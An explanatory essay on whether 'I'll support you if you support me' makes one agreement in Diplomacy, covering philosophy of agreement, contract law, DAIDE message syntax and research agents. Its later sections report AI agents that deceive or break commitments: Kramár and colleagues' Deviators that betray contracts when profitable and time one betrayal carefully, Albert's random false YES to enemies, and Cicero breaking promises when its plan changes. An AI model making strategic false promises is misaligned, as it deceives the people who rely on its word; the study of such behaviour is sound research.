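3. The formal system can itself prove that S is true if S is provable. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove S, and both programs find the proof and give support.

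FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. It can also cooperate with a FairBot written in another programming language. FairBot comes very close to carrying out "I'll support you if you support me" literally, although it acts on a proof about the other player's order rather than the order itself.

The method requires code that the other side can analyse. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models could read 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, so it misjudged roughly one program in eight. Predicting a program that is reading one's own code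 is harder. A language model that plays Diplomacy directly doesn't give its partner a short program to read, and the partner sees only its messages and, later, its orders.

### Contracts that execute automatically

Players could also let a mediator act for them. In one of the arrangements that Tewolde and colleagues tested, the mediator announces in advance what it will do in every case, and each player chooses whether to hand over its decision. A mediator for France and England could order both supports if both players hand over their decisions, and withhold that player's support if only one does. If England hands over its decision, France gets 2 by doing the same and at most 0 by choosing for itself.

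Tewolde and colleagues also tested contracts under which players pay each other according to their actions. In the game where withholding always gives the higher payoff, a contract could require a player who receives support without giving it to pay the other player 2. The withholder would then get 3 − 2 = 1, and the giver −1 + 2 = 1.

| | England supports | England withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **France supports** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
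| **France withholds** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

France now does better by supporting, whatever England does, so it no longer needs to predict England's order. A penalty that nobody receives would also reduce the withholder's payoff to 1, but it would leave the giver with −1 and a reason to hesitate. Any payment greater than 1 makes support the better order for France whether England supports or withholds. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments with language models, contracts and mediators produced cooperation more effectively than repeated play or reputation did.

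Diplomacy has no money for such payments. But software could enforce the promised orders directly, and some researchers have built Diplomacy programs with binding deals.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that negotiate contracts of this kind in a different game. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, and each must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. Each has plenty of chips in one colour and none in the other player's colour, so they often need each other's help. Without a contract, players can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, then refuse when the time comes.

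In one version of the contract, a separate language model turns the negotiated terms into a list of squares, payers and colours. Once both players have accepted the list, the software makes each payment when a player tries to enter a listed square. A player who has too few chips to pay gets a final score of zero. In another version, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the model rereads the negotiation at each move to decide whether the agreement covers that move.

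On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with the automatic list and 46 per cent with the ordinary-language contract. Wyse and colleagues found that the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with the ordinary-language version made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often citing the contract as a reason. The experiment was small. Six models played only against copies of themselves, and all but one played each board once under each arrangement.

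Players in that game take turns, so the contract secures a payment that falls due later. For France and England, the software would have to enter two support orders at the same deadline. The agreement would have to specify the exact orders, A Kie S French A Bur–Mun for England and A Bel S English F Nth–Hol for France, because "Let's support each other" doesn't identify them. Once both players had accepted those terms, the software could enter both orders without checking either against the other, because each would follow from that acceptance.

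## Do two conditional promises make one agreement?

Without software to enter the orders for them, France and England can rely only on each other's promises. If each promises only "I'll support you if you support me," neither breaks its promise if both give support or if both withhold it. The promises therefore don't oblige either player to bring about the outcome they both want.

If France does nothing, England has a complaint only if France owed it something, so a betrayal checker must represent what France owed. Even without an obligation, each player may give support simply because it expects the other to, if the consequences of betrayal are bad enough, but that expectation only predicts what they will do.

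### Agreements as joint decisions

Margaret Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, rejects philosophers' usual description of an agreement as an exchange of promises. She argues against it at greater length in a companion paper, "Is an Agreement an Exchange of Promises?" In her main example, Mike proposes that he walk the dog at three and that Jane feed it at five, and Jane says, "That's fine." Gilbert thinks that both obligations begin at the same moment and that neither can exist without the other. She also thinks they are unconditional, so Mike's obligation is simply to walk the dog.

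Gilbert considers several promises that Mike and Jane might have made instead:

- Mike promises to walk the dog, and Jane promises to feed it. Mike's obligation begins before Jane's. If he fails to walk the dog, Jane still has to feed it, because nobody but Jane can break Jane's promise.
- Mike promises to walk the dog on condition that Jane promises to feed it, and Jane makes that promise. The obligations may now begin together, but Jane's would still survive Mike's failure.
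- Mike promises to walk the dog if Jane feeds it, and Jane promises to feed it if Mike walks it. Neither has a reason to act yet, because nothing they know gives either of them a reason to expect the other to act.

France and England are in this last position when each promises support only in return for support.

Gilbert proposes instead that an agreement is a joint decision. A person who decides to do something accepts that they are to do it. When Mike and Jane agree, they jointly accept that he is to walk the dog and she is to feed it. For this to happen, each must express willingness to the other, and both must know that each has done so. Gilbert calls the result a joint commitment and compares it to a string that takes two people to hold taut. Mike could cancel a decision of his own whenever he liked, but he needs Jane's consent to cancel a joint one. If either of them breaks the commitment,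 it no longer binds either of them.

England's "Agreed" meets these conditions. Both players have shown that they are willing to exchange support, and both have seen the messages. From then on, France has an unconditional obligation to give support into Holland, and England has one to give support into Munich.

A conditional offer can still lead to an agreement. Gilbert imagines e-mailing someone she knows only by name to ask whether that person would answer all her messages if she answered all of theirs. She thinks a reply of "Yes" could make an agreement, even though the two have had no other contact. She also thinks an agreement made under pressure is still an agreement, so if England said "Agreed" only because France had threatened London, England would still owe its support.

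Gilbert later explained promises themselves as joint commitments, so that even a one-sided promise requires something from its recipient. Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, reject that account, drawing on the early twentieth-century philosopher Adolf Reinach. They argue that a promise does not always need acceptance. If they are right, France could be bound by its promise to England before England replies. England would still owe nothing until it made a promise of its own, so its reply matters on either account.

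### Promises given in exchange for promises

Kent Bach defended the usual view in "Terms of Agreement" (1995). He replied that the people in Gilbert's examples exchange promises only in a weak sense, and that promises exchanged in a fuller sense can make up an agreement.

Two friends who happen to give each other books at Christmas have not traded books, because neither gave a book in order to get one. Similarly, if France promises to support England into Holland, and England separately promises to support France into Munich for reasons of its own, they have made two promises but no bargain.

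France's actual message can be read as offering a promise in exchange for one from England. On this reading, France promises nothing until England replies "Agreed", which both accepts France's promise and gives England's. The condition is now England's promise, which France can check before it writes its orders. Once England has replied, France owes its support unconditionally.

Gilbert would still object that one party can remain obligated after the other has broken a promise, as Jane does when she has to feed the dog after Mike has let her down. The objection is strong when a bargain covers two phases. Suppose England promises support in the spring and France promises support in the autumn, but England then withholds its support. If the promises are separate, France still has to support England in the autumn, which hardly any player would accept. Gilbert's account avoids this result because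 England's breach ends the whole agreement.

The objection matters much less within one phase, because France can't withhold its support over a breach it hasn't yet seen. Gilbert and a defender of exchanged promises can disagree about what an agreement consists of and still agree about what each player owes when writing orders.

*Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) takes a position between them, in which the two promises depend on each other through the parties' motives. Each party believes that they will promise if and only if the other does, and this belief leads them to promise. This fits negotiations in Diplomacy well. France offers its support to get England's, and it knows that England will reciprocate for the same reason. But a motive for making a promise is not a condition for keeping it. France may have promised only because it hoped to get into Munich, and still owe its support after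 giving up that hope.

### "Then I will"

In *How To Share An Intention*, David Velleman (1997) asks how two people can make one decision. Deciding something normally settles it. If I decide what we will both do, I seem to leave you nothing to decide, and if I leave your part to you, I haven't decided what we will do. When two people lift a sofa, each can decide to lift one end, but neither can settle alone whether the sofa leaves the ground.

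Velleman's answer starts from the words "I will if you will". If each person's action had to wait for the other's, neither would start. Velleman follows an earlier suggestion of Gilbert's and takes the condition to be the other person's commitment, so the sentence means roughly "I'm willing if you're willing". FairBot makes a similar substitution when it acts on a proof that its opponent will cooperate instead of waiting for the opponent to act.

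In Velleman's example, one person says, "I'll go for a walk if you will," and the other answers, "Then I will." Applied to France and England, the exchange works like this:

1. France says that it will support England if England commits itself to supporting France. It has now expressed its own commitment, subject to that condition.
2. England answers, "Then I will." This meets France's condition. England's commitment depended on France's in the same way, and France has already given it.
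3. Neither statement has an unmet condition left, so together they amount to "We will".

Velleman thinks the two statements together form a single intention that both speakers share. He relies on John Searle's theory, in which an intention is a representation that causes an action by representing itself as causing it. Someone in an armchair who says "I'm going out for a walk" may get up partly to avoid having said something false. Velleman suggests that the statement itself can then be an intention. Two people's statements can work in the same way when each speaker must either act or have spoken falsely.

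"Agreed" is close in meaning to "Then I will". If England had answered, "Well, I'll support you if you support me," it would have sounded as though it hadn't been listening, because France had already said it was willing. Velleman calls that answer mildly uncooperative, but it can still complete the exchange if both players are talking about willingness, though it gets them no closer to an agreement if both are talking about orders. A wary England might well choose such an answer because it could be about either willingness or orders.

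The two conditional promises may be circular. France commits itself on condition that England makes a similar commitment, and England commits itself on condition that France makes one similar to England's, so it isn't obvious that either has specified anything. Velleman replies that if the commitments have a gap, they share it, and so can still be alike. Gilbert calls "conditional commitment" a relatively crude description of what each party expresses. The problem seems less serious for France and England, because they have named the units and provinces and so know what each would be committed to doing.

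Lying is a bigger difficulty for Velleman's account. He notes that an insincere "I promise" still makes a promise, but an insincere "I intend" isn't an intention. If France planned from the start to withhold support, its message did not tend to make it give support, so the two players never shared an intention. The account also assumes that speakers would rather not have said something false, and many Diplomacy players don't mind doing so. It explains how two sincere players can commit themselves without either going first, but explaining what a liar owes requires going back to what the liar promised.

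### Who has to perform first in contract law

Judges have faced the same problem of who goes first, although the rules of Diplomacy leave every agreement unenforceable and Gilbert points out that the legal analysis of contracts doesn't settle what people mean by an agreement in everyday life.

The leading English case is *Kingston v Preston*, decided in 1773. Preston, a silk merchant, had promised to hand over his business to Kingston, who had promised to provide security for the payments. Kingston did not provide adequate security but sued for the business, arguing that Preston's promise did not depend on his own. Lord Mansfield disagreed, and Preston won. Mansfield distinguished three ways the promises in a bargain can be related, shown here with examples from Diplomacy.

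| Relation between the promises | Example | Does France owe support if England gives none? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each player promises support whatever the other does | Yes |
| One depends on the other | England is to give support in the spring, and France in the autumn | No |
| Performances due at the same time | Both are to give support in the spring | Only if England has at least offered to perform |

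When a bargain is performed in stages, the order usually shows which promise depends on which. Chest of Books' *Absolute Promises*, an extract from an old legal handbook, gives the rule that the promise to be performed first is independent, while performance of the later promise depends on it. If England promises support in spring and France promises support in autumn, England must give its support without waiting for anything from France, and France owes its support only if England has done so.

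Under section 234 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, promises that can be performed at the same time are due at the same time, unless the wording or circumstances indicate otherwise. By that rule, Kimi-K2's undated promise to move its army to Tuscany would probably have been due in the same phase as the Italian withdrawal it demanded. Diplomacy players have no such rule, but simultaneous performance is a sensible first guess about what an undated offer means.

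### Tender and hidden orders

When both performances are due together, lawyers call each a concurrent condition of the other. LexisNexis' *commercial transactions excuses for nonperformance* explains that neither party has to perform until the other has. Taken literally, this is the same as "I will if you will", and a buyer and a seller could each wait forever for the other to perform first.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts §238* (1981) avoids the deadlock by accepting either performance or an offer to perform, provided the party making the offer shows that it can perform at once. Lawyers call such an offer a tender. For example, a seller can hold out the goods and ask for payment before letting go of them. If the buyer then refuses to pay, the buyer is in default, and the seller hasn't risked losing the goods without being paid.

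Treitel (1988), in *Remedies for Breach of Contract*, explains that a defendant can resist a claim if the claimant has neither performed nor tendered performance, or is not ready and willing to perform. But a party who renounces the contract in advance excuses the other from any further offer to perform, as Page notes in *The Law Of Contracts*.

Courts can be strict about what counts as a tender. In the American case *Petterson v. Pattberg*, Petterson came to Pattberg's door with the money to accept an offer, but Pattberg withdrew the offer before Petterson could hand the money over. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Petterson v. Pattberg* defines tender as offering or attempting to perform, and reports that the court held, "perhaps implausibly", that Petterson had not yet done so.

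France can show that it is able to help, since everyone can see its army in Belgium, but it can't hold out its support order and ask England for one in return. A message saying "I've entered my support" is only another promise, because France can usually change the order until the deadline, and a screenshot has the same weakness. By the time England sees an order that France can't take back, England can't change its own orders either. A tender works because the other side can still respond to it, but in Diplomacy the offer to perform and the performance become visible at the same moment.

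### When a conditional offer isn't yet a promise

Promise theory, a framework from 2004, describes how independent agents (people, programs or machines) cooperate. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, bases it on the rule that no agent can promise on another's behalf. "We'll each support the other" therefore has to be treated as two promises, one from France and one from England.

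Burgess writes a promise of *b* that depends on *c* as +*b*|*c*. One of his examples is "if the book arrives, I will read it by Monday". He argues that this is "not yet a promise" until somebody has promised *c* and the speaker has accepted that promise and told the recipient so.

Suppose *b* is France's support into Holland and *c* is England's support into Munich. France's offer is +*b*|*c*. England promises *c* by replying "Agreed". France then has to signal that it accepts England's help, perhaps by confirming that it will attack Munich as planned. Until both messages arrive, England has no grounds for treating France's support as promised.

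This helps identify which messages are missing from a negotiation, but it doesn't remove the circle by itself. England may mean that it promises *c* only if France gives *b*, and then each promise depends on the other again. Burgess allows such loops in contracts. In his account, the parties draw up the whole set of promises, and each then signs, which amounts to promising its approval. Signing works much like acceptance in Gilbert's account, except that it leaves the two agents with separate promises rather than a joint commitment.

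A promise in this theory also creates no duty. A related paper, *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026), describes a promise as "neither a guarantee, nor an obligation". It only declares an intention, and the declaration may be inaccurate. That fairly describes a message in Diplomacy, but it makes the theory a poor guide to whether a player has betrayed someone.

### Who is at fault when neither player gives support?

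Suppose England answers "Agreed" and neither player then orders the promised support. If each promised only to support a player who supported it, neither is at fault. The other accounts lead to different answers.

On Gilbert's account, both players broke the agreement, and neither breach excuses the other. Gilbert holds that a joint commitment stays in full force until it is broken. England could have changed its orders at any time before the deadline, so it hadn't yet broken the agreement while France was still writing. Both breaches took effect together, so France can't claim that England's breach had already ended the agreement and released France from it.

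If the two players exchanged promises in the fuller sense, each promised support in return for the other's promise, and both had those promises before they wrote their orders. If neither then ordered support, the natural conclusion is that both broke their promises. France can't excuse itself by saying that England gave no support, because France's promise was never conditional on England's order.

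The answer is less clear on Velleman's account because it depends on whether the players meant what they wrote. If both meant it and later changed their minds in secret, each abandoned a decision they had made together. If both were lying, they never shared an intention, though each may still have broken a promise. An opponent usually can't tell these cases apart, but researchers sometimes can, because the models in Duffy and colleagues' games wrote private notes on their intentions.

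Promise theory instead holds the receiver responsible for relying on a promise, because under Burgess's "Downstream Principle" the receiver has the final power over the outcome. France could have looked for another source of support into Munich, and England could have done the same for Holland. The principle may be good advice for a player, but it would also blame the victim of a one-sided break for trusting a partner who lied.

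Contract law comes close to the original puzzle. Under section 238, each player's duty depends on the other's performing or offering to perform. In the puzzle neither did, so neither has a good claim against the other. Mansfield remarked in *Kingston v Preston* that, when performances are due together, it isn't certain that either party has to act first. But if France ordered its support and England didn't, England's support was due because France had performed, and England is in breach.

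The legal result for a mutual failure is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule on concurrent conditions determines whether one party can recover from another, and it makes sense to refuse a claimant who did nothing. A betrayal checker instead has to establish whether France and England each did what they had agreed to do, so France's failure still counts even if England has no standing to complain about it.

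The rule also exists to protect people from handing over their goods before they can see the money, and hidden orders make that protection impossible. Anyone who accepts a same-phase exchange knows they must give their support without seeing whether they are getting any, and England seems to have accepted those terms when it wrote "Agreed". For a single phase, then, Mansfield's independent promises seem a better legal model than concurrent conditions, even though each player made its promise only to obtain the other's.

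## How have Diplomacy languages and agents written these offers down?

A program that bargains in Diplomacy needs an exact format for its offers, so its designers have to decide whether mutual support is one agreement or a conditional promise. Most have treated it as one agreement, although the best-known message language can express both.

### One agreement in DAIDE

The Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE, lets programs by different authors play and negotiate through a shared server. Its language, defined in *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax*, consists of three-letter tokens and brackets. The language has numbered levels, each including those below it, and a game's level determines what its players can discuss.

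At level 10 of DAIDE, one power can propose an arrangement with the token PRP. The arrangement is agreed once every recipient has answered YES to the proposer and to all the other recipients. Level 20 adds XDO, an arrangement that a unit will receive a particular order. Level 30 adds AND, which groups several arrangements so that the recipient must accept or reject them together. DAIDE gives "I support you and you support me" as an example of how AND is usually used.

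France's offer to England would look like this, with AMY for an army, FLT for a fleet, SUP for support and MTO for a move:

`PRP (AND (XDO ((ENG AMY KIE) SUP (FRA AMY BUR) MTO MUN)) (XDO ((FRA AMY BEL) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO HOL)))`

In DAIDE, England accepts by sending YES followed by the entire proposal. This reply contains both support orders, so a betrayal checker can find England's promise there without looking up the original offer. If a human player just writes "Agreed", the checker has to get the details from the other player's message.

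Once England has accepted, each power owes one support order, whether or not the other gives its own. AND ties the two acceptances together, so England can't accept support into Holland while declining to give support into Munich. If neither power orders its support, both have broken the agreement. XDO concerns only the order itself, so England keeps its side by ordering the support, even if a German attack cuts it.

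This version doesn't oblige France to attack Munich, so England could give the promised support and find that the French army never moved. France could make the two attacks binding as well by listing them in the AND with the two supports.

Either power can cancel its proposal or acceptance, but only until everyone has replied. After that, a later agreement that conflicts with the first replaces it, or either power can override the agreement by itself with FCT, the token for stating a fact. For example, England could use FCT to announce that its army in Kiel will not support France after all, which would give France a chance to change its orders.

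### A conditional offer in DAIDE

DAIDE's conditional token, IFF, arrives only at level 100. Logicians use the same three letters for "if and only if", but DAIDE's list of tokens gives the meaning simply as "If". A condition follows IFF, and a further message follows the token THN. The sender can add ELS and another message for the case where the condition fails. France's offer becomes:

`IFF (XDO ((ENG AMY KIE) SUP (FRA AMY BUR) MTO MUN)) THN (PRP (XDO ((FRA AMY BEL) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO HOL)))`

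In this message, France doesn't ask England to do anything, and England owes nothing. France offers support if England gives support, but without an ELS part, France doesn't say what it will do otherwise. The two formats therefore give different results when an exchange fails, assuming England has accepted and France's conditional proposal counts as a promise.

| What happened | Offer written with AND | Offer written with IFF |
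|---|---|---|
| Only England gave support | France is in breach | France is in breach |
| Only France gave support | England is in breach | Nobody is in breach |
| Neither gave support | Both are in breach | Nobody is in breach |

In DAIDE's example of IFF, England tells Russia that if Russia does not build a fleet on the north coast of St Petersburg, England proposes to support a Russian fleet into Sweden in spring 1902. If Russia does build there, England insists on supporting a German fleet into Sweden instead. Builds take place in winter, so the players will know which part applies before they write their spring orders.

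The grammar doesn't require such a gap. It allows any arrangement as the condition and any message after THN, whichever comes first. France can use IFF even when both supports are due in the same phase, but the offer makes little sense if the condition is that England has ordered its support. By the time France could check that, the phase its own proposal concerns would be over. Under DAIDE's rules, powers should not try to agree on a proposal that lies wholly in the past.

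Replacing the second PRP with FCT would make the message closer to a conditional promise, since France would be stating what it will do instead of making a proposal that needs another reply. The timing problem would remain. DAIDE doesn't define when an XDO condition is met, so it seems permissible, and more useful, to treat the condition as met when England *agrees* to order its support. Velleman changes "I will if you will" in the same way, replacing an action with a commitment. But once England has agreed and France has promised its support in return, they have made an exchange they could have written with AND.

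DAIDE also has better ways to arrange for help given now to be returned later. The token FOR attaches a date to an arrangement, so France could make its autumn support depend on England's spring support. At level 110, XOY records that one power owes another a favour. DAIDE's example is "You support me to X, and I owe you", with the form of the favour still undecided.

DAIDE's level 30 token ORR, meaning "or", can express the truth-table version of France's promise. France would propose that either England does *not* order its support or France does order its own. If England gave no support, that alone would satisfy the arrangement. People are unlikely to phrase a bargain that way in conversation, and ORR is meant for choices between moves, but a program could send such a proposal.

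DAIDE has a format for accusations, EXP, which a power can use to ask another to explain its moves in a given turn in view of a message it sent earlier. The accused can admit the conflict, deny having sent the message, apologise, or answer that the moves and the message don't conflict. If neither power gave support, France could reasonably choose the last answer after making its offer with IFF, but not after making it with AND and having it accepted.

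### Albert's rules for a breach

A program that receives these messages still needs its own rules for deciding when another player has broken an agreement. Albert, a DAIDE program by Jason van Hal, has a different rule for each type of arrangement, as his programming notes in *Coding Press* (2013) explain:

- Peace ends if the other power moves, retreats or supports a unit into a province that contains one of Albert's units or supply centres. Some neighbouring provinces also count, such as Wales when Albert plays England.
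- A demilitarised zone ends if the other power moves, retreats, builds or supports a unit into it.
- An alliance requires no particular activity, so a lazy ally doesn't breach it.
- An agreement about an order ends if the other power "doesn't do what it says it will do".

Albert treats a breach of peace or of a demilitarised zone as an act of war and cancels all its other agreements with the offender. The notes describe no such consequence for a missing order, so withholding a promised support is apparently a less serious breach than attacking.

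The rule for orders depends only on what the other power promised and did, so it applies even when Albert also failed to give support. This is own-order scoring, in which each player is judged only on whether they gave the order they promised.

Albert can respond to a proposal containing AND, but it doesn't send any. It offers and requests support in separate proposals, and it sends a power a new proposal only when none involving that power are outstanding. If Albert played France, it might ask England for support into Munich, wait for a reply, and then offer support into Holland. England could reject the request and then accept the offer, leaving Albert obliged to give support without receiving any. For a program that negotiates this way, mutual support is two unconditional promises made in the same phase, without even the shared acceptance that AND provides.

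Albert can also lie when it answers an enemy's proposal. If it would honestly reject the proposal, a random element may make it answer YES anyway. It is honest with allies and neutral powers, and the 2013 version doesn't make deceitful proposals. A one-sided break by Albert could therefore begin with a false YES to an enemy's offer.

BANDANA is a later framework for Diplomacy programs that negotiate. Both the framework and the competition that used it treated confirmed deals as binding, so neither France nor England could have withheld its support after confirming their exchange. This rule is convenient for studying which deals programs make, but it prevents researchers from seeing whether programs would keep those deals by choice.

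### Contracts that restrict both players

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied both binding and breakable agreements. They started with neural networks that had learned to play Diplomacy without communicating, by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning (trial and error). They then added methods for negotiating contracts about the next turn.

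In their system, an action is a complete set of orders for one player's units, and a contract is a pair of restrictions on two players' actions. For France and England, it would be:

*D* = (*R*<sub>France</sub>, *R*<sub>England</sub>)

*R*<sub>France</sub> contains every set of French orders in which the army in Belgium supports England into Holland. *R*<sub>England</sub> contains every set of English orders in which the army in Kiel supports France into Munich. A player violates the contract by choosing an action outside its own set. The contract is joint because both players must agree to the same pair of restrictions, but once they have, each is bound whatever the other does.

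Kramár and colleagues tested two ways of reaching a contract. In one, the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players has only one possible contract, and it takes effect if both propose it. Their peace contract forbids each player to attack the other's units or supply centres, or to help anyone else do so. Since the two proposals count equally, neither player has to commit first.

The Propose-Choose protocol is closer to France's offer. Each player may propose one contract to every other player, and then chooses one from all those it has made or received. Two players have an agreement only if they choose the same contract. Each contract specifies the orders for every unit of both players, so France and England would have to settle their attacks and the orders for all their other units as well as the two supports. (A small refinement lets players indicate that they would accept either of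 the two contracts they have proposed to each other.)

The agents look for good contracts by simulating what might happen with and without each one. In the Propose-Choose protocol, they rank contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two players' gains over having no deal. With the invented payoffs from the earlier one-phase prisoner's dilemma, mutual support gives each player 2 instead of 0, for a product of 4. Under a contract where only England gives support, France gets 3 and England gets −1. The formula counts England's loss as zero gain, so the product is 0. The agents therefore tend to prefer exchanges that help both sides.

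When contracts were binding, negotiating agents using Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. With peace contracts, the advantage was 56 per cent. Each result comes from 10,000 games.

### Agents that break their contracts

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break the contracts they had accepted. A Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had never made an agreement, so it complies only if it would have chosen the promised orders anyway.

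A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, estimates the value of its best compliant action and its best action overall, and breaks the contract if doing so looks better. "Conditional" here means almost the opposite of what it means in a conditional promise, where a player gives support if the partner does. This agent may withhold support *because* it expects to receive some. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts, and even Simple Deviators had a significant advantage.

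The researchers tested two defences. Both start when a player sees its partner take an action outside the partner's half of the contract, and both last for the rest of the game:

- A Binary Negotiator makes no further agreements with the offender.
- A Sanctioning Agent chooses actions that improve its own chance of winning and reduce the offender's, giving the two aims equal weight.

Refusing further deals with deviators greatly reduced their advantage and sometimes reversed it. Sanctions worked better, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

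Whether France punishes England depends on England's own orders, even if France also withheld support. The main experiments didn't test this rule much, because the agents that punished others always kept their own contracts. The results show that punishing one-sided breaks can deter them, but provide much less evidence about how players should respond when both sides fail to give support.

Kramár and colleagues also created a Learned Deviator to find the best time to betray a group of six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is low enough. The researchers tried different thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each combination. The best settings gave these results:

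| | Peace contracts | Contracts specifying every order |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |

With sanctions, agents kept almost all their agreements, but they chose carefully which few to break. An agent that honours 99.8 per cent of its contracts may still plan to break the most important one. The arrangement also wasn't completely stable, because punishing another agent can hurt the punisher's own game, and an agent that learned from experience might stop punishing or start breaking contracts itself.

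### Cicero's paired plans

Cicero, an agent from Meta, negotiated with people in ordinary English instead of formal contracts. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an online league, where it scored more than twice the human players' average (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Its language model wrote each message from an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it was addressing.

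One of their diagrams shows an exchange similar to France's offer. Cicero, playing Austria, asks Italy for support into Bohemia, and Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. A possible answer begins "Sure thing!" and claims that Austria has already ordered the support. An intent for France's offer would similarly contain France's orders to attack Munich and support England, and England's orders to attack Holland and support France.

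Cicero's half of the intent was the action it currently planned to take. The other half was the action that was best for Cicero among those that the other player seemed reasonably likely to choose and that people might plausibly discuss at that point. The pair is therefore a joint plan that can't express conditions. It isn't a contract, because Cicero could include England's support before England had agreed to anything.

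The training method also removed conditions. Bakhtin and colleagues needed to label millions of human messages with intents, so they trained another model to predict what both players would do if the conversation stopped after a given message. To make this model treat the plan as settled, they added an invented message from each player saying "I've entered those orders." An unanswered "support me and I'll support you" would so tend to receive the same label as an accepted exchange. The labels were sensible for teaching a model to write messages that match a plan, but they can't show whether a promise was conditional or accepted.

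They also tried to keep lies out of that labelling model's training data by removing the 5 per cent of turns that seemed most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". On a small test set, the finished labels matched the content of the messages 97 per cent of the time.

### When Cicero changed its plan

Cicero recalculated its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest plan when the turn ended. It could therefore make a promise that matched its plan and break it a few minutes later:

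1. Cicero, playing France, plans to support England into Holland and offers to do so. England agrees.
2. Germany sends a message that changes Cicero's predictions. The best plan now uses the army in Belgium for something else.
3. The turn ends before Cicero tells England. Cicero plays the new plan, while England gives the support it promised.

This would be a one-sided break even though Cicero's offer matched its plan when it was sent. A checker that compares promises with orders would flag it, but one that looks for lies might not.

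Cicero kept no list of promises that it had to carry out. Earlier messages affected its choice through a formula that rated each possible action. The formula added Cicero's expected score to 0.003 times the natural logarithm of the probability that a human player would choose that action after the same conversation. A promise to support England would normally make that support more probable, and so raise its rating slightly.

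If the conversation makes the promised action ten times as probable as an alternative, the bonus for keeping the promise is 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, on a scale where the players' scores add up to 1 and average about 0.143. Cicero would break the promise if the alternative improved its expected score by more than that. The bonus could decide between actions of similar value, but it could hardly make Cicero keep a promise that significantly lowered its expected score. Cicero also didn't consider how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game, so the risk of losing England's trust gave it no further reason to keep the promise.

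The league games allowed five minutes for each negotiation, and separate machines handled Cicero's conversations with different players. A new message from Germany didn't interrupt a message Cicero was already writing to England, so Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that its messages could be slightly out of date. A filter removed many messages that contradicted Cicero's current plan, but it couldn't correct a promise Cicero had sent before the plan changed.

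Talking nevertheless made Cicero's supports for other players' units more effective and better coordinated than those it would have ordered before any conversation, though still less so than supports between pairs of human players. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", and other researchers later tested that description by counting Cicero's broken commitments.

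### Why most designs leave out the condition

Of these designs, only DAIDE's IFF makes one player's support an explicit condition of the other's, and DAIDE's own example doesn't use it within a single phase. Pairs of orders are more practical because a program playing France can estimate what happens if France and England both give support, then enter its own order when the turn ends. It couldn't act on a condition about England's order in the same phase.

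The condition is instead that the other player accepts, as in an exchange of promises. Under AND or either of Kramár and colleagues' protocols, France owes nothing unless England accepts the same exchange. Cicero's intents don't even record acceptance, so a checker that treated them as a record of agreements would flag England for breaking promises it never made.

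## What do existing betrayal measures do with these offers?

Most researchers who measure betrayal in Diplomacy work from ordinary messages, so they first have to decide what a message commits its sender to. One study recorded whether players meant what they wrote, two compared promises with orders, and one estimated how tempting a betrayal would be. All four produce a yes-or-no result, with no separate category for a promise whose condition was not met.

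### Whether the sender meant it

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) had players label their own lies as they played. Players in twelve online games wrote to each other through a bot on the chat service Discord, which delivered each message only after its sender had marked it as true or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. Players used a standard definition of lying, which is saying something one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener. They had no middle option, and a long message that mixed truth and lies counted as a lie.

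The players sent 17,289 messages and marked about 5 per cent of them as lies. In the two games that Peskov and colleagues kept for testing, recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies. The best computer model also caught ten of those 42. About half of the ten contained the word "support", which suggests that specific lies are easier to catch than vague ones.

These labels measure intent because the sender chooses one before the recipient sees the message. France would label its offer before England agreed to it and before the deadline for orders. If France meant the offer but later changed its mind and withheld its support, the label would still be "true". If France planned a betrayal but later changed its mind and gave England everything it had promised, the offer would still be labelled a lie.

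Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) collected similar labels in later games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and found a case in which a player apparently changed their mind. Germany asked whether they could keep Burgundy clear, and France answered, "Yes, we can do that." France marked the answer as true, then ordered a unit into Burgundy.

Experts also reviewed 1,611 messages from four of those later games. The senders had marked 75 as lies and the experts picked out 16, but only three messages were in both groups. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that players' labels aren't always correct, though the players and the experts may have been labelling different things. A player can lie about a friendship, or about what Turkey said, without any order contradicting it.

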